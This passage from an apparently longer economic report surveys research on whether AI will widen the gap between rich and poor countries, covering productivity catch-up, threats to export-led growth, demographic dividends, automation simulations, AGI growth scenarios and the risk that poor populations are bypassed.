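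Poor countries could fall further behind even if AI never replaced a single worker. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, leave job losses out of their analysis and ask how long countries stay unproductive. They divided countries into four groups by total factor productivity relative to the United States, and followed 1,097 movements within and between the groups, each over five years, from 1960 to 2015. Countries in the lowest group had productivity below about 65% of the American level. If the chance of still being in a group five years later is p, the average time to leave it is:

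T = 5 / (1 − p)

For the lowest group, p was 0.886, which gives an average stay of 44 years. Countries took 16 years on average to leave the lowest group for capital, and about 32 to leave the lowest group for human capital, which here mainly reflects years of schooling. They built schools and bought machines much faster than they learned to combine them well. This matches Comin and Mestieri's finding that technologies reached poor countries long before people there used them intensively.

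Imam and Temple then looked for the level of human capital at which the odds of leaving the lowest productivity group changed most. Their best estimate was 67.6% of the American level. Countries below that level took 64.8 years on average to leave the group, while countries above it took 25.4 years. When they split each year's countries at the median instead, the times were 79 and 28 years. A comparison using test scores, available for 69 countries, gave a smaller gap of 42 against 28 years.

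The 67.6% cutoff is not a suitable target for education ministers, because its margin of error runs from about 40% to 84%, and Imam and Temple warn that it is neither causal nor a true tipping point. Countries with more schooling also tend to have better managers, banks and public administration. Once Imam and Temple allowed for each country's exact starting productivity and income, human capital no longer helped to predict which countries would leave the lowest group, but it still predicted how fast productivity grew. A country whose human capital was higher by a tenth of the American level had productivity growth about two percentage points higher over five years.

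To illustrate what AI might change, Imam and Temple altered the odds of a country moving between groups. In one scenario, AI helps countries at all levels improve, and the average time in the lowest group falls from 44 years to 29. In another, it mainly helps countries that already have strong skills, and that average rises to 59 years. After a century, 34% of countries would be in the lowest group in the first scenario and about 55% in the second. Imam and Temple chose how much AI changes the odds, so these figures show how much is at stake but not which scenario is likelier.

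Small differences in skill might lead to very different outcomes, and Suzusho's *AI Investment and Economic Growth* offers one theoretical reason. In its model, AI pays off only above a minimum level of investment and works better with skilled people. Investing and training are worthwhile only if people expect others to do the same. Two similar countries could then have very different outcomes because their people held different expectations.

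### The threat to export-led growth

Alonso and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that some industries are better for growth than others and that workers learn by producing, a large omission that they acknowledge. In the model, if a garment factory moves from Dhaka back to Ohio, Bangladesh loses the factory's sales but no future skills. Deric Cheng, research director of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, thinks the loss of future skills could be the greatest danger. His *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) describes three ways AI could keep poorer countries from climbing the development ladder.

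AI could close off exports of digital services, which several countries hoped would let them develop without relying on factories. Kenya, for example, wants to add a million jobs in business process outsourcing over five years. According to Cheng, remote work for foreign companies pays two to four times as much as manufacturing. But it is also easy to automate, because software can serve customers anywhere without shipping anything, and each additional answer costs almost nothing. Once the software does the job well enough, hardly any wage will be low enough for workers to compete with it.

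Cheng expects AI to raise the capital that a new manufacturing exporter needs. Poor countries could once start with sewing machines and use the profits to buy better equipment, but competitive clothing factories increasingly use AI to cut cloth and manage stock. In the past, simple industries moved to poorer countries as wages rose. Owners who can automate have less reason to move, so factories might stay in China or Viet Nam instead of moving to Ethiopia.

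The third danger is that countries may learn less by exporting. In Bangladesh, this learning depended on Daewoo's trainees moving to other factories. A plant that needs only a dozen technicians cannot spread skills this way, even if it exports just as much. A country could therefore attract investment and export a lot without getting the broader development that used to come with them.

Cheng's argument is strongest for digital services. On manufacturing, he concedes that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effects, and the decline in factory jobs he describes began well before generative AI. He also assumes that AI systems could replace a remote worker entirely, perhaps by the end of the 2020s. If they still need a lot of human help, outsourcing firms might instead use them to offer more complex services. As alternatives, he suggests industries that depend on local knowledge or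 physical presence, such as health care, education and tourism. These would employ people, but apart from tourism they would earn little foreign currency.

### What could reverse the result

In all these models, poor countries can still gain, most obviously through cheaper imports. Suppose a country sells $100 million of clothes and spends the money on medicines and machinery. If automation cuts the price of clothes by 20% and the price of its imports by 10%, the same exports buy 11% less. If import prices fall by 30% instead, they buy 14% more. A country does best if AI makes what it buys cheaper without competing with what it sells. Even if the country gains overall, the benefit is spread across everyone who buys imported goods, while the loss falls on garment workers, for whom cheaper medicine may not make up for a lost wage. Coefficient Giving adds that people still need an income to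 buy the new products, however cheap they become.

AI could also do the work of experts whom poor countries lack. Daniel Björkegren, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, reports that fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income ones. Tools that help such workers therefore favour rich countries. But if AI could do the knowledge work by itself, a small manufacturer with little education could ask it for a product design or a marketing strategy that would otherwise take a team of specialists. Björkegren's argument implies that poor countries may gain more from AI that replaces workers, at least in professions where they have few, although people in rich countries who worry about jobs often want AI that assists workers instead. Medicine is one such profession, since Kenya has about two doctors for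 every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States.

This could weaken even the first of Alonso and colleagues' channels. In their one-good model with two kinds of worker, skilled workers receive 30% of income in both countries. The rich country has 15 times the output per person but also 15 times the proportion of skilled workers, so a skilled worker earns the same in both. A machine that replaced skilled workers would therefore be equally worth using in either country. In reality, as Björkegren observes, educated people can often earn more by moving abroad. Rich countries would therefore still have a stronger incentive to use such a machine, but the difference would be much smaller than for unskilled work.

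This can raise incomes only if a shortage of expertise is holding people back. Björkegren doubts that millions of data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, because other things limit what those farms produce. Similarly, a correct diagnosis is of little use in a clinic without medicines. AI also has less data to use where shops, clinics and schools keep few digital records.

Work that cannot be traded across borders gives poor countries another form of protection. A machine in Ohio cannot cut hair or repair a roof in Lilongwe, and putting a robot there makes no sense while local workers cost so little. Most people in poor countries do farm work or provide local services, so the direct effect on them could be slight. They may still suffer indirectly, because people who lose export jobs compete for other work, which pushes down wages, and spend less in local shops. The country must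 also keep exporting something to pay for imported fuel and machinery. It is less certain that local demand can employ everyone where the working-age population is growing quickly.

The outlook would be much better if AI automated office work but robots remained clumsy or expensive. Coefficient Giving concedes that its prediction of a widening gap depends on machines doing most physical work. If they didn't, young countries could specialise in physical goods for export, and richer customers elsewhere could buy more of those goods with the money they saved on software. Factory exports would then be more promising than call centres, but several African governments have planned on the opposite.

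Falling prices for AI are harder to judge because they bring both the gains and the losses forward. Coefficient Giving estimates how many years a poor country will trail a rich one in automating as:

D = h log₂ c

Here h is the time it takes for machine costs to halve, and c is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poor country than in the rich one. If c is 10 and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. If they halve every year, it is a little over three. A faster fall in machine costs therefore helps poor countries catch up in using AI. But it also means that a machine that costs $10 an hour today would fall to $4, the cost at which it undercuts the export workers, in 16 months instead of four years.

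Customers' prices must also fall, not just the AI company's costs. If a few suppliers keep prices high, poor countries could lose export work to AI as soon as it becomes slightly cheaper than their workers, while local clinics and small firms still cannot afford to use it widely. Strong competition would make AI affordable for them, but it would not save the export jobs. The Philippines, for example, could lose call-centre income to the same cheap AI that improved its rural clinics. Whether the country gained overall would depend on how much it had earned from call centres and how limited its clinics had been.

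## Population models and the demographic dividend

Most of the people who start work in the next thirty years will do so in poorer countries, whose governments have long treated a young workforce as an asset. These governments hope for a demographic dividend, the rise in income per person that can follow when the working-age share of the population grows. Suppose 52 of every 100 people work and each worker produces $1,000 a year. Income per person is then $520. If the number of workers rises to 62 and each still produces $1,000, income per person rises 19%, to $620.

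*World Population Prospects 2024*, from the population division of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, explains how such a change comes about. Fertility falls quickly and stays low while the larger generations born earlier reach working age. For a few decades, workers have fewer children to support and still few old people. Then the large generations retire, and the share of workers falls again.

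A larger share of adults in the population raises incomes only if those adults can find jobs, since somebody has to support those who cannot. When families have fewer children, parents and governments also need to spend part of the money this saves on better schooling for each child. Other savings need to go into machines, buildings and roads, or each worker will have less equipment to work with.

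In a 2017 Project Syndicate column, Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued that politicians and business leaders in countries such as India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tanzania were misusing the term "demographic dividend" to describe fast population growth itself. The original idea depended on falling fertility. Where fertility stays high, a country gains children about as fast as it gains workers. Turner expected technology to make matters worse, because machines were taking over the jobs young people would need.

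### What larger workforces did in the past

The usual success stories come from East Asia. Turner says South Korea, China and some other countries in the region gained a huge demographic dividend over forty years. High savings paid for a fast-growing stock of machinery and buildings, which a smaller next generation inherited. Small families could also afford more education for each child.

The change in age structure explains only a little of East Asia's growth by itself. The IMF's *G20 Background Note on the Implications of Aging and Migration* (2025) reports that large emerging economies, including China and India, had about 85 dependants for every 100 people of working age in 1960 and about 45 by 2010. The working-age share therefore rose from 54% to 69%, which would have raised income per person by 28% if output per worker had stayed the same. China's economy grew about 15-fold between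 1991 and 2023 alone. Nearly all of that growth came from higher output per worker, so the dividend mattered mainly to the extent that it helped pay for the machines and schooling that made workers more productive.

South Africa added workers with much less success. Its economy doubled over the same period, but the IMF attributes more than 85% of the increase to growth in the working-age population, so output per working-age adult barely rose. India's economy grew eightfold, and the larger working-age population accounts for about half of that growth. Japan is now in the late stage of the cycle, and Americas Quarterly estimates that ageing has reduced its growth by about 0.57 percentage points a year since 2000.

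Asia's experience suggests that labour markets can absorb enormous numbers of people. Lam and Leibbrandt (2023), in *Demographic Challenges for Global Labor Markets in the 21st Century*, point out that the world added 3 billion working-age people between 1970 and 2020, two thirds of them in Asia. Unemployment did not rise significantly in most of the countries where numbers grew fastest. But unemployment is a poor measure of success where few people can afford to be without work, because even a graduate who sells phone credit at the roadside counts as employed. Lam and Leibbrandt warn against using it to judge Africa.

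### Where the new workers will live

In the coming decades, growth in the working-age population will move from Asia to Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 700 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2025. Using the UN's 2022 projections, Lam and Leibbrandt expect it to have 1.3 billion by 2050 and 2.3 billion by the end of the century. By 2050 it will be the only major region where this age group is still growing. For every additional person of working age to have a job, the region will need about 2 million new jobs a month by 2035, or roughly 24 million a year. The IMF's estimate is lower, up to 15 million a year by 2030. Niger, a country of 26 million people, will need 650,000 new jobs a year for the next thirty years.

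Africa's working-age population is growing by about 3% a year, only slightly faster than Asia's was at its peak in 1979. Africa's growth is unusual in having lasted at such rates for decades, whereas Asia and Latin America sustained them only briefly because their fertility fell fast. African women still had about 4.5 children on average in 2020. The number of dependants for every 100 Africans of working age fell only slowly, from about 95 in the 1980s to about 80 in 2020, so most of any African dividend still lies ahead.

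South Asia is further along in the demographic transition. Lam and Leibbrandt expect India's working-age population to grow by 11% in the 2020s but only 1.5% in the 2040s. India therefore has perhaps two decades to employ its largest generations. Pakistan's population will keep growing for longer, and UN DESA expects it to overtake that of the United States.

The demographic dividend is nearly over in much of Latin America. The UN regional commission ECLAC's *Demographic Observatory, 2025. Low fertility in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) puts fertility at 1.8 children per woman in Latin America and 1.5 in the Caribbean, both below the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Brazil's working-age population will grow by only 3% in the 2020s and shrink by 5% in the 2040s. Americas Quarterly lists Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica as countries where the dividend has already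 peaked. UN DESA estimates that it will last another 10 to 20 years in Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador. Rivero's *Perspectives from Latin America and the Caribbean and cooperation avenues with China* (2026) concludes that the region did not make full use of its dividend.

Latin America is also ageing at lower incomes than Europe did. *Economic impacts of population ageing in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Cecchini, Comelatto and colleagues, 2025) projects that the share of the region's population aged 65 and over will rise from 9.9% in 2024 to 18.9% by 2050. A fall in the value of labour would affect Latin America and Africa differently. Latin America has already had most of its dividend and will soon be short of workers, a problem that AI could ease, while Africa is counting on a dividend that would arrive just as machines improve.

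The figures for 2050 are fairly reliable, but those for 2100 depend on how many children today's children have. UN DESA's central estimate for sub-Saharan Africa in 2100 is 3.3 billion people, with a 95% range from 2.7 to 4.5 billion. *New study: global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026* (2026), a Chinese press report from Red Star News, describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author in which world population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056, lower and earlier than the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If fertility in Africa fell that fast, both the demographic dividend and population ageing would come sooner.

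### The dividend when the labour share falls

A simple formula shows why the dividend depends on how much labour contributes to production:

y = A × k^(1−a) × w^a

Here y is output per person, A is total factor productivity, k is capital per person and w is workers per person. The labour share, a, also measures how strongly output responds to more workers, so at a = 0.55, a 1% rise in workers raises output by about 0.55%.

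Suppose again that workers rise from 52% to 62% of the population and that capital per person stays the same. If a is 0.55, output per person rises by about 10%. If machines do most of the work and a is only 0.1, it rises by less than 2%, because output then depends mostly on capital per person, which hasn't changed.

Workers do worse than these averages because more of them share the same capital. In a competitive market, the formula implies that the average wage falls by about 8% when a is 0.55 and by about 15% when a is 0.1. The population as a whole still gains because more of its members are earning.

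Whatever the value of a, income per person rises by the full 19% of the opening example only if capital grows in line with the number of workers. But when a is 0.1, almost all of the gain comes from the extra capital, which would have raised incomes nearly as much without the extra workers. A country in that position would have good reason to care more about its interest rates and electricity supply than about the age of its population.

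Population growth without a rising share of workers is worse. If the population doubles while the capital stock stays fixed, each person has half as much capital. Output per person then falls by about 27% if a is 0.55 and by about 46% if a is 0.1. Countries do keep investing, but fast population growth makes it expensive to keep capital per person from falling. UN DESA expects sub-Saharan Africa's population to grow by 79% between 2024 and 2054, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a country whose capital is worth three years of its income must invest 6% of its income every year to equip the additional people, besides replacing whatever wears out.

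The formula treats every worker as employed and equally skilled, and it omits land, trade and foreign investment. It also gives output rather than income. If a is 0.1 and foreigners own the machines, most of what the country produces belongs to them. But whatever lowered a that far would probably raise total output too. The comparison therefore shows how much additional workers are worth in each kind of economy, but not whether people would be poorer in the automated one. The value of 0.1 is also not a forecast. At a labour share of 0.4, the dividend would be about 7% and the loss from a doubled population about 34%.

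### Why ageing countries automate

Countries with few young workers have the strongest reason to automate. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries which aged faster between 1990 and the mid-2010s also adopted more industrial robots. The IMF reports their estimate that ageing explains 35% of the variation in robot adoption among members of the OECD, most of which are rich countries. Automation may also explain why rich countries that aged quickly did not grow more slowly than others, even though older workforces tend to innovate less. South Korea and Germany, for instance, used many more machines.

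Employers in an ageing country might once have dealt with a shortage of workers by moving production to a young country that had plenty. The more they automate instead, the fewer jobs move. They also fund the development of machines that may later become cheap enough to compete with workers anywhere. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied factory robots, and much of the variation in robot use has causes other than ageing. An office that buys AI software may be responding to its price or quality rather than a shortage of staff.

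### A simulation of population change and automation

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, August 2026) combines population projections with automation in one model. The model groups more than 150 countries, home to 99% of the world's people, into 17 regions. Simulated people work, save, have children, retire and die at rates that match the UN's projections. Capital moves to wherever it earns most. Each year, every region uses either its 2017 production method or a newer one that relies more on capital and highly skilled workers, whichever produces more.

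Benzell and colleagues ran the model with the UN's 2017 and 2024 population projections and with three speeds of automation. In the slowest scenario, which continues past trends, the new method raises capital's share of American output from 34% in 2017 to 37% in 2050. The share reaches 44% in the middle scenario and 60% in the fastest, which they call transformative AI. The table uses the 2024 population projections.

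| Region | People aged 25–54 in 2017, 2050 and 2100 (millions) | Share of world output in 2017 and 2100, slowest automation | Year it takes up the new method, fastest automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 133, 144, 147 | 16.4%, 14.4% | 2018 |
| China | 660, 459, 170 | 16.6%, 14.9% | 2042 |
| India | 542, 709, 511 | 6.9%, 11.8% | Not by 2100 |
| Bangladesh, Indonesia, Viet Nam and others nearby | 331, 404, 305 | 6.6%, 7.8% | 2092 |
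| Middle East and North Africa, with Pakistan and Ethiopia | 350, 625, 810 | 8.7%, 13.3% | Not by 2100 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without South Africa | 225, 577, 994 | 2.2%, 3.9% | Not by 2100 |
| Brazil | 90, 84, 53 | 2.5%, 1.5% | Not by 2100 |
| Mexico | 50, 61, 43 | 2.1%, 1.4% | 2097 |
| Rest of Latin America and the Caribbean | 113, 143, 105 | 3.2%, 2.3% | Not by 2100 |

Most poor regions never automate because their labour is too cheap for automation to be profitable, but they still suffer when other regions do. The regions that automate need so much capital that the world's real interest rate reaches 7.4% in 2050 under the fastest automation, compared with 2.8% under the slowest. Investors move their money to those regions. American output in 2050 is 90% higher under the fastest automation than under the slowest, while sub-Saharan Africa's is 20% lower and world output is only 2% higher.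 By 2100, world output is 23% higher, but sub-Saharan Africa's is 23% lower.

Sub-Saharan Africans nevertheless become richer in the model. Output per person in the region, at the model's prices, rises from about $3,500 in 2017 to about $12,100 in 2100 under the slowest automation, or $9,300 under the fastest. As a share of the American level, it falls from 5.9% to 4.6% under the slowest automation, or 1.6% under the fastest.

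Lower fertility also brings a temporary dividend in the model. When Benzell and colleagues assumed half a child fewer per woman everywhere, world output per person was 9.5% higher in 2050, because there were fewer children to support and people saved more. By 2100 the advantage had almost disappeared. Ageing also brought automation forward. With the UN's newer projections, which include far fewer Chinese births, China adopted the new method in 2024 instead of 2028 in the slowest automation scenario.

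Sub-Saharan Africa's poor results come partly from an assumption. Benzell and colleagues set each region's productivity growth to match an outside forecast, which implied that sub-Saharan Africa would not close any of its productivity gap this century. The simulation therefore cannot test the main hope for AI in poor countries, which is that it would make their firms, clinics and farms more productive. It also does not allow a country to use a cheap chatbot while keeping its other methods. The model may be too optimistic in other respects, because it assumes that the whole world makes a single product, so no region can lose its export market to foreign machines as a call centre in Manila might.

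Ageing countries that fund pensions by taxing wages face a further difficulty. Under the fastest automation, wages make up so little of American income that the payroll tax needed to fund pensions rises to 37.5% by 2100, compared with 28.2% under the slowest. Total taxes still take a smaller share of income, because the economy is much larger. Latin American governments could face the same problem if AI reduced wages' share of income there, and would have to tax profits or spending instead.

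### What could still employ the young

Migration looks like a solution, since young countries have the workers that old ones lack. UN DESA's *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026) projects that the number of people aged 15 to 24 will fall by nearly 24% in high- and upper-middle-income countries between 2025 and 2050, and rise by 16% in poorer ones. By then, 69% of the world's young people will live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, up from 59%. The benefits to receiving countries are large. In Benzell and colleagues' model, ending immigration would leave the American economy 39% smaller in 2100.

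Migration could transform the lives of people who leave sub-Saharan Africa, and their remittances help their families, but rich countries would have to admit many times more people than they do now to make much difference to African job markets. The UN expects net migration to the United States from all countries to be about 1.3 million in 2050, a year in which sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population will grow by 27 million. The IMF also warns that countries of origin can lose the health workers, teachers and technicians they need most. UN DESA estimates that El Salvador's working-age population in 2054 would be more than 11% larger without migration. Ageing countries could also fill jobs with machines instead of migrants, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest many will.

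Machines may not take over care work soon, because washing and dressing a frail person takes dexterity and trust. Demand for care will grow. Cecchini and colleagues expect the number of people aged 80 and over in Latin America and the Caribbean to rise from 12 million in 2024 to 37 million in 2050. But this need creates paid jobs only if somebody can pay for the care, and they note that the region lacks well-established welfare states. Daughters and wives may do much of the work unpaid. Africa has few old people, so paid care work for Africans would again depend mainly on migration.

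Building, repairs and cooking also require manual labor, and Africa's growing cities will need plenty of all three. But pay for such work depends on what local customers can afford, so these jobs can keep many people employed without bringing the rise in income expected from the demographic dividend.

Young populations could plausibly learn to use AI faster than old ones, but this doesn't establish that young countries will adopt it sooner. The IMF cites research that links ageing workforces to slower innovation and fewer new businesses. Africa's new workers have also spent longer at school than any generation before them, although Lam and Leibbrandt find that the quality of their education still lags behind other regions. Yet robots spread fastest in ageing countries, because employers there had more reason to buy them. Firms in a rich, ageing country such as Germany also have more money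 to reorganise their work around AI than firms in a young, poorer country such as Nigeria. Young people who use AI well may still struggle to find a first job, since the Indian evidence suggests that employers cut entry-level hiring most.

Large populations can also provide large home markets, which would let firms grow without exporting. India has an advantage because its 1.4 billion or so people live under one government. Sub-Saharan Africa will have even more people by 2050, but they live in dozens of countries and have little to spend. In Benzell and colleagues' slowest scenario, the region has four times as many people as the United States in 2050 and an economy about a fifth as large. Under the fastest automation, its economy is less than a tenth the size of the US economy. Home markets could still grow quickly if AI made farmers and small firms more productive, because they would spend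 their higher incomes on other people's work. Having more young people looking for jobs would not by itself have that effect.

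## Long-run scenarios with general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. If robots could also do nearly all physical work, people who lost jobs to machines could no longer count on finding other work that machines did badly. Wages would fall as machines became cheaper, and income would depend less on work and more on owning capital, land, energy or minerals, or on receiving transfers from people who owned them.

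Suppose the people of a rich country earn $60 of every $100 from work and $40 from property, while those of a poor country earn $90 from work and $10 from property. If automation cuts wages by 80% and triples the income from property, the rich country's income rises to $132 and the poor country's falls to $48. The poor country would do much better if it owned copper or lithium that the machines needed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that the value of an AI system to society depends partly on who owns it and who can use it.

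General AI could also make economies grow much faster. Extra machines now bring diminishing returns because they need people to work alongside them. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the growth rate in that case as:

g = sq − δ

If a dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 56% of output in new machinery, and 10% of machinery wears out each year, the economy grows by 18% a year and doubles about every four years. Shortages of land, energy or materials could keep growth far below that.

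### How a lead in time becomes a gap in output

Suppose country A is always five years ahead of country B. With constant growth, both economies double every 20 years. With accelerating growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 20 years, then 10, then 5. The accelerating paths follow 40/(40 − t) for A and 40/(45 − t) for B, where t is the year.

| Year | A and B, constant growth | A as a multiple of B | A and B, accelerating growth | A as a multiple of B |
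|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.00 and 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 2.00 and 1.68 | 1.19 | 2.00 and 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 2.83 and 2.38 | 1.19 | 4.00 and 2.67 | 1.50 |
| 35 | 3.36 and 2.83 | 1.19 | 8.00 and 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 39 | 3.86 and 3.25 | 1.19 | 40.00 and 6.67 | 6.00 |

Country A stays five years ahead, but as growth accelerates, that lead means a growing gap in output. Country B is also richer in year 39 than it would have been with constant growth. The formula gives A infinite output in year 40, so real growth would have to slow before then.

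### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

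Davidson expects growth to accelerate because AGI would let people turn output into more labour, as chips and robots, which would produce more output to invest. If countries neither traded nor copied each other's technology, they would all move along the same accelerating curve, with larger economies further along it. Country B in the table could simply be one that starts 11% smaller than country A.

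Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the others behind. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half, and the United States and its allies together are already past it. Cutting off trade would still be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a country whose economy was doubling every year might accept a short-term loss or separate from the others gradually.

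Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enrich American companies. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind.

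Events in 2026 suggest that a leader might try. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. In June his government had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled the models for every customer within hours. It restored them on July 1. The United States can evidently stop foreigners from using its best models at short notice, but this time Americans lost access too.

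In online discussion of Davidson's analysis, critics doubted that copying the leader's technology would help other countries much. If superintelligent AI designed a machine, engineers with weaker tools might need months or years to work out how to build it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that other countries would also have capable AI, and that companies such as ASML could bargain for a large share of the gains. Much depends on how long the leader stays ahead and how quickly robots can build more robots. Another critic pointed out that a larger economy does not give a country control over a nuclear-armed one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, although he thinks a large enough technological lead could eventually defeat nuclear deterrence. Most poorer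 countries do not have nuclear weapons, though India and Pakistan do.

A country's economic lead might end once it had little left to invent and others caught up. But it could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy from space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources. He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He thinks this is unlikely, though less so than he did at first.

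Fast automation need not lead to dominance on this scale. Benzell and colleagues' simulation fixes productivity growth in advance and lets capital cross borders. Under the fastest automation it considers, the United States produces 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China produces 16.9%. The spread of technology would also help countries with many factories that American AI could improve, such as Germany, much more than countries with few, such as Malawi.

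### Catch-up growth after AI

Poor countries could fall far behind even if nobody tried to exclude them. Coefficient Giving begins its 2026 analysis with Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Coefficient Giving assumes that AI speeds up growth in the richest economies and that poorer countries get the same boost after a delay.

An online calculator lets readers choose the numbers. In the central case, frontier economies, which here include China, automate all their remaining tasks over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poorer countries follow ten years later. Latham-Proença bases the delay on Comin and Mestieri's data, in which the slowest adopters of the internet, personal computers and mobile phones were six to eight years behind the fastest. He adds a few years because poor countries also use new technologies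 less intensively. He takes the 18% from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and does not present it as a forecast.

The calculator compares two futures for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, one with the ten-year delay and one without it. Once both have received the full boost, the ratio between their incomes is:

R = e^(BD)

B is the increase in the annual growth rate and D is the delay in years. With B at 0.16 and D at 10, R is 4.95, so after 25 years the delay leaves poorer countries with about a fifth of the income they would otherwise have had.

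They would still be much richer than today. Latham-Proença's equations imply that average income would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 with the delay and about $108,000 without it. With no boost from AI, it would reach about $7,800.

The income lost over the 25 years has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 times the world's current annual output. Coefficient Giving also uses a scale on which a 1% rise in income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. On that scale, ending the delay would be worth as much as saving 1.86 billion lives, and shortening it by one year would be worth as much as saving 115 million. These figures help a funder compare grants, but they are not estimates of how many people would die because of a delay.

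The results depend heavily on the assumption of full automation. If AI and robots took over only half of the remaining human tasks, growth would reach 7.7%, and the same formula would give an income ratio of about 1.8 instead of 4.95. Faster progress would make each year of delay more costly, though it would also shorten the delay. The model leaves out trade, capital flows, migration and the ownership of AI, any of which could widen or narrow the gap.

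It may also be too optimistic in assuming that poor countries eventually get the whole boost. Some never reached the frontier's level of electricity use, for example, so "ten years behind" may misdescribe their position. But AI could shorten the delay by supplying some of the expertise that poor countries lack.

Coefficient Giving describes four possible futures after the 25 years. The gap could stay at about five to one, keep growing, close because the boost to frontier growth fades, or close because poor countries start to grow faster than rich ones. The last would be best, but it requires growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy rather than from expensive machines, whose owners will charge for them.

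### Exploited or bypassed

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) considers what would happen if the world economy stopped needing most people in poor countries. Colonial powers exploited the people they ruled but depended on their labour. An automated economy might bypass most people in poor countries, who would then lose the bargaining power that workers, taxpayers and customers have today.

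Lechuga López and Lara argue in their March 2026 paper that exclusion can begin long before robots do all the work. Lenders, insurers and governments increasingly let software help decide who gets loans, cover or contracts. Lechuga López and Lara expect such systems to favour people who are "machine-legible", meaning they have a stable identity, traceable transactions and measurable output. A tailor in Lagos who works for cash might have an identity card but no record of her sales or output. If a bank's software refuses her a loan, she cannot expand into a business that would generate the missing records. Rich people in poor countries would probably remain well connected, so exclusion would depend on class as well as nationality.

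Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures. In the best, location stops mattering because everyone has access to expert knowledge. In the worst, the world economy no longer needs most people in poor countries. They think the most likely outcome is a more extreme version of today's inequality.

The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often such exclusion happens. AI could also make informal workers easier to assess. Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen found in 2020 that mobile-phone records helped predict whether people would repay loans, including people with no formal credit history. The tailor might get her loan if the bank used such records, though she would have to give up some privacy.

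A local economy could survive being bypassed, because people could go on working for one another. A country would be in much more trouble if automated companies abroad took the export sales that pay for its imports, or bought up its land and energy.

Lechuga López and Lara concede that natural resources would remain valuable, but they expect companies to extract them with little local labour. Control of resources can give a government power. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled within the year. Yet Congo has been very poor for decades despite its mineral wealth. A government also loses leverage if buyers can find another supplier or a substitute.

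Poorer countries matter as markets today. Based on Coefficient Giving's figures, low- and middle-income countries outside China produce about $23 trillion a year, a fifth of world output. Most of that comes from larger middle-income economies such as India and Brazil, while low-income countries produce less than 1% of the world total. But if wages collapsed, even a country with a large population could become a small market.

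Votes in international bodies provide some protection, but not much. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where Africa has 54 of the 193 members. In November 2023 African governments proposed negotiating a UN tax convention, and a General Assembly committee approved this by 125 votes to 48, although most rich countries opposed it. The United States left the talks in February 2025. Votes at the IMF and the World Bank depend largely on economic size, so countries that fell far behind could also lose influence there.

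People could lose bargaining power over their own governments too. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' work and taxes less, and may give less weight to what they want. Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose governments share a good deal of their oil wealth, but their citizens have little say in how they are governed. In a poor country without oil or AI companies, the government would have less to share.

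### Amodei's hopeful case

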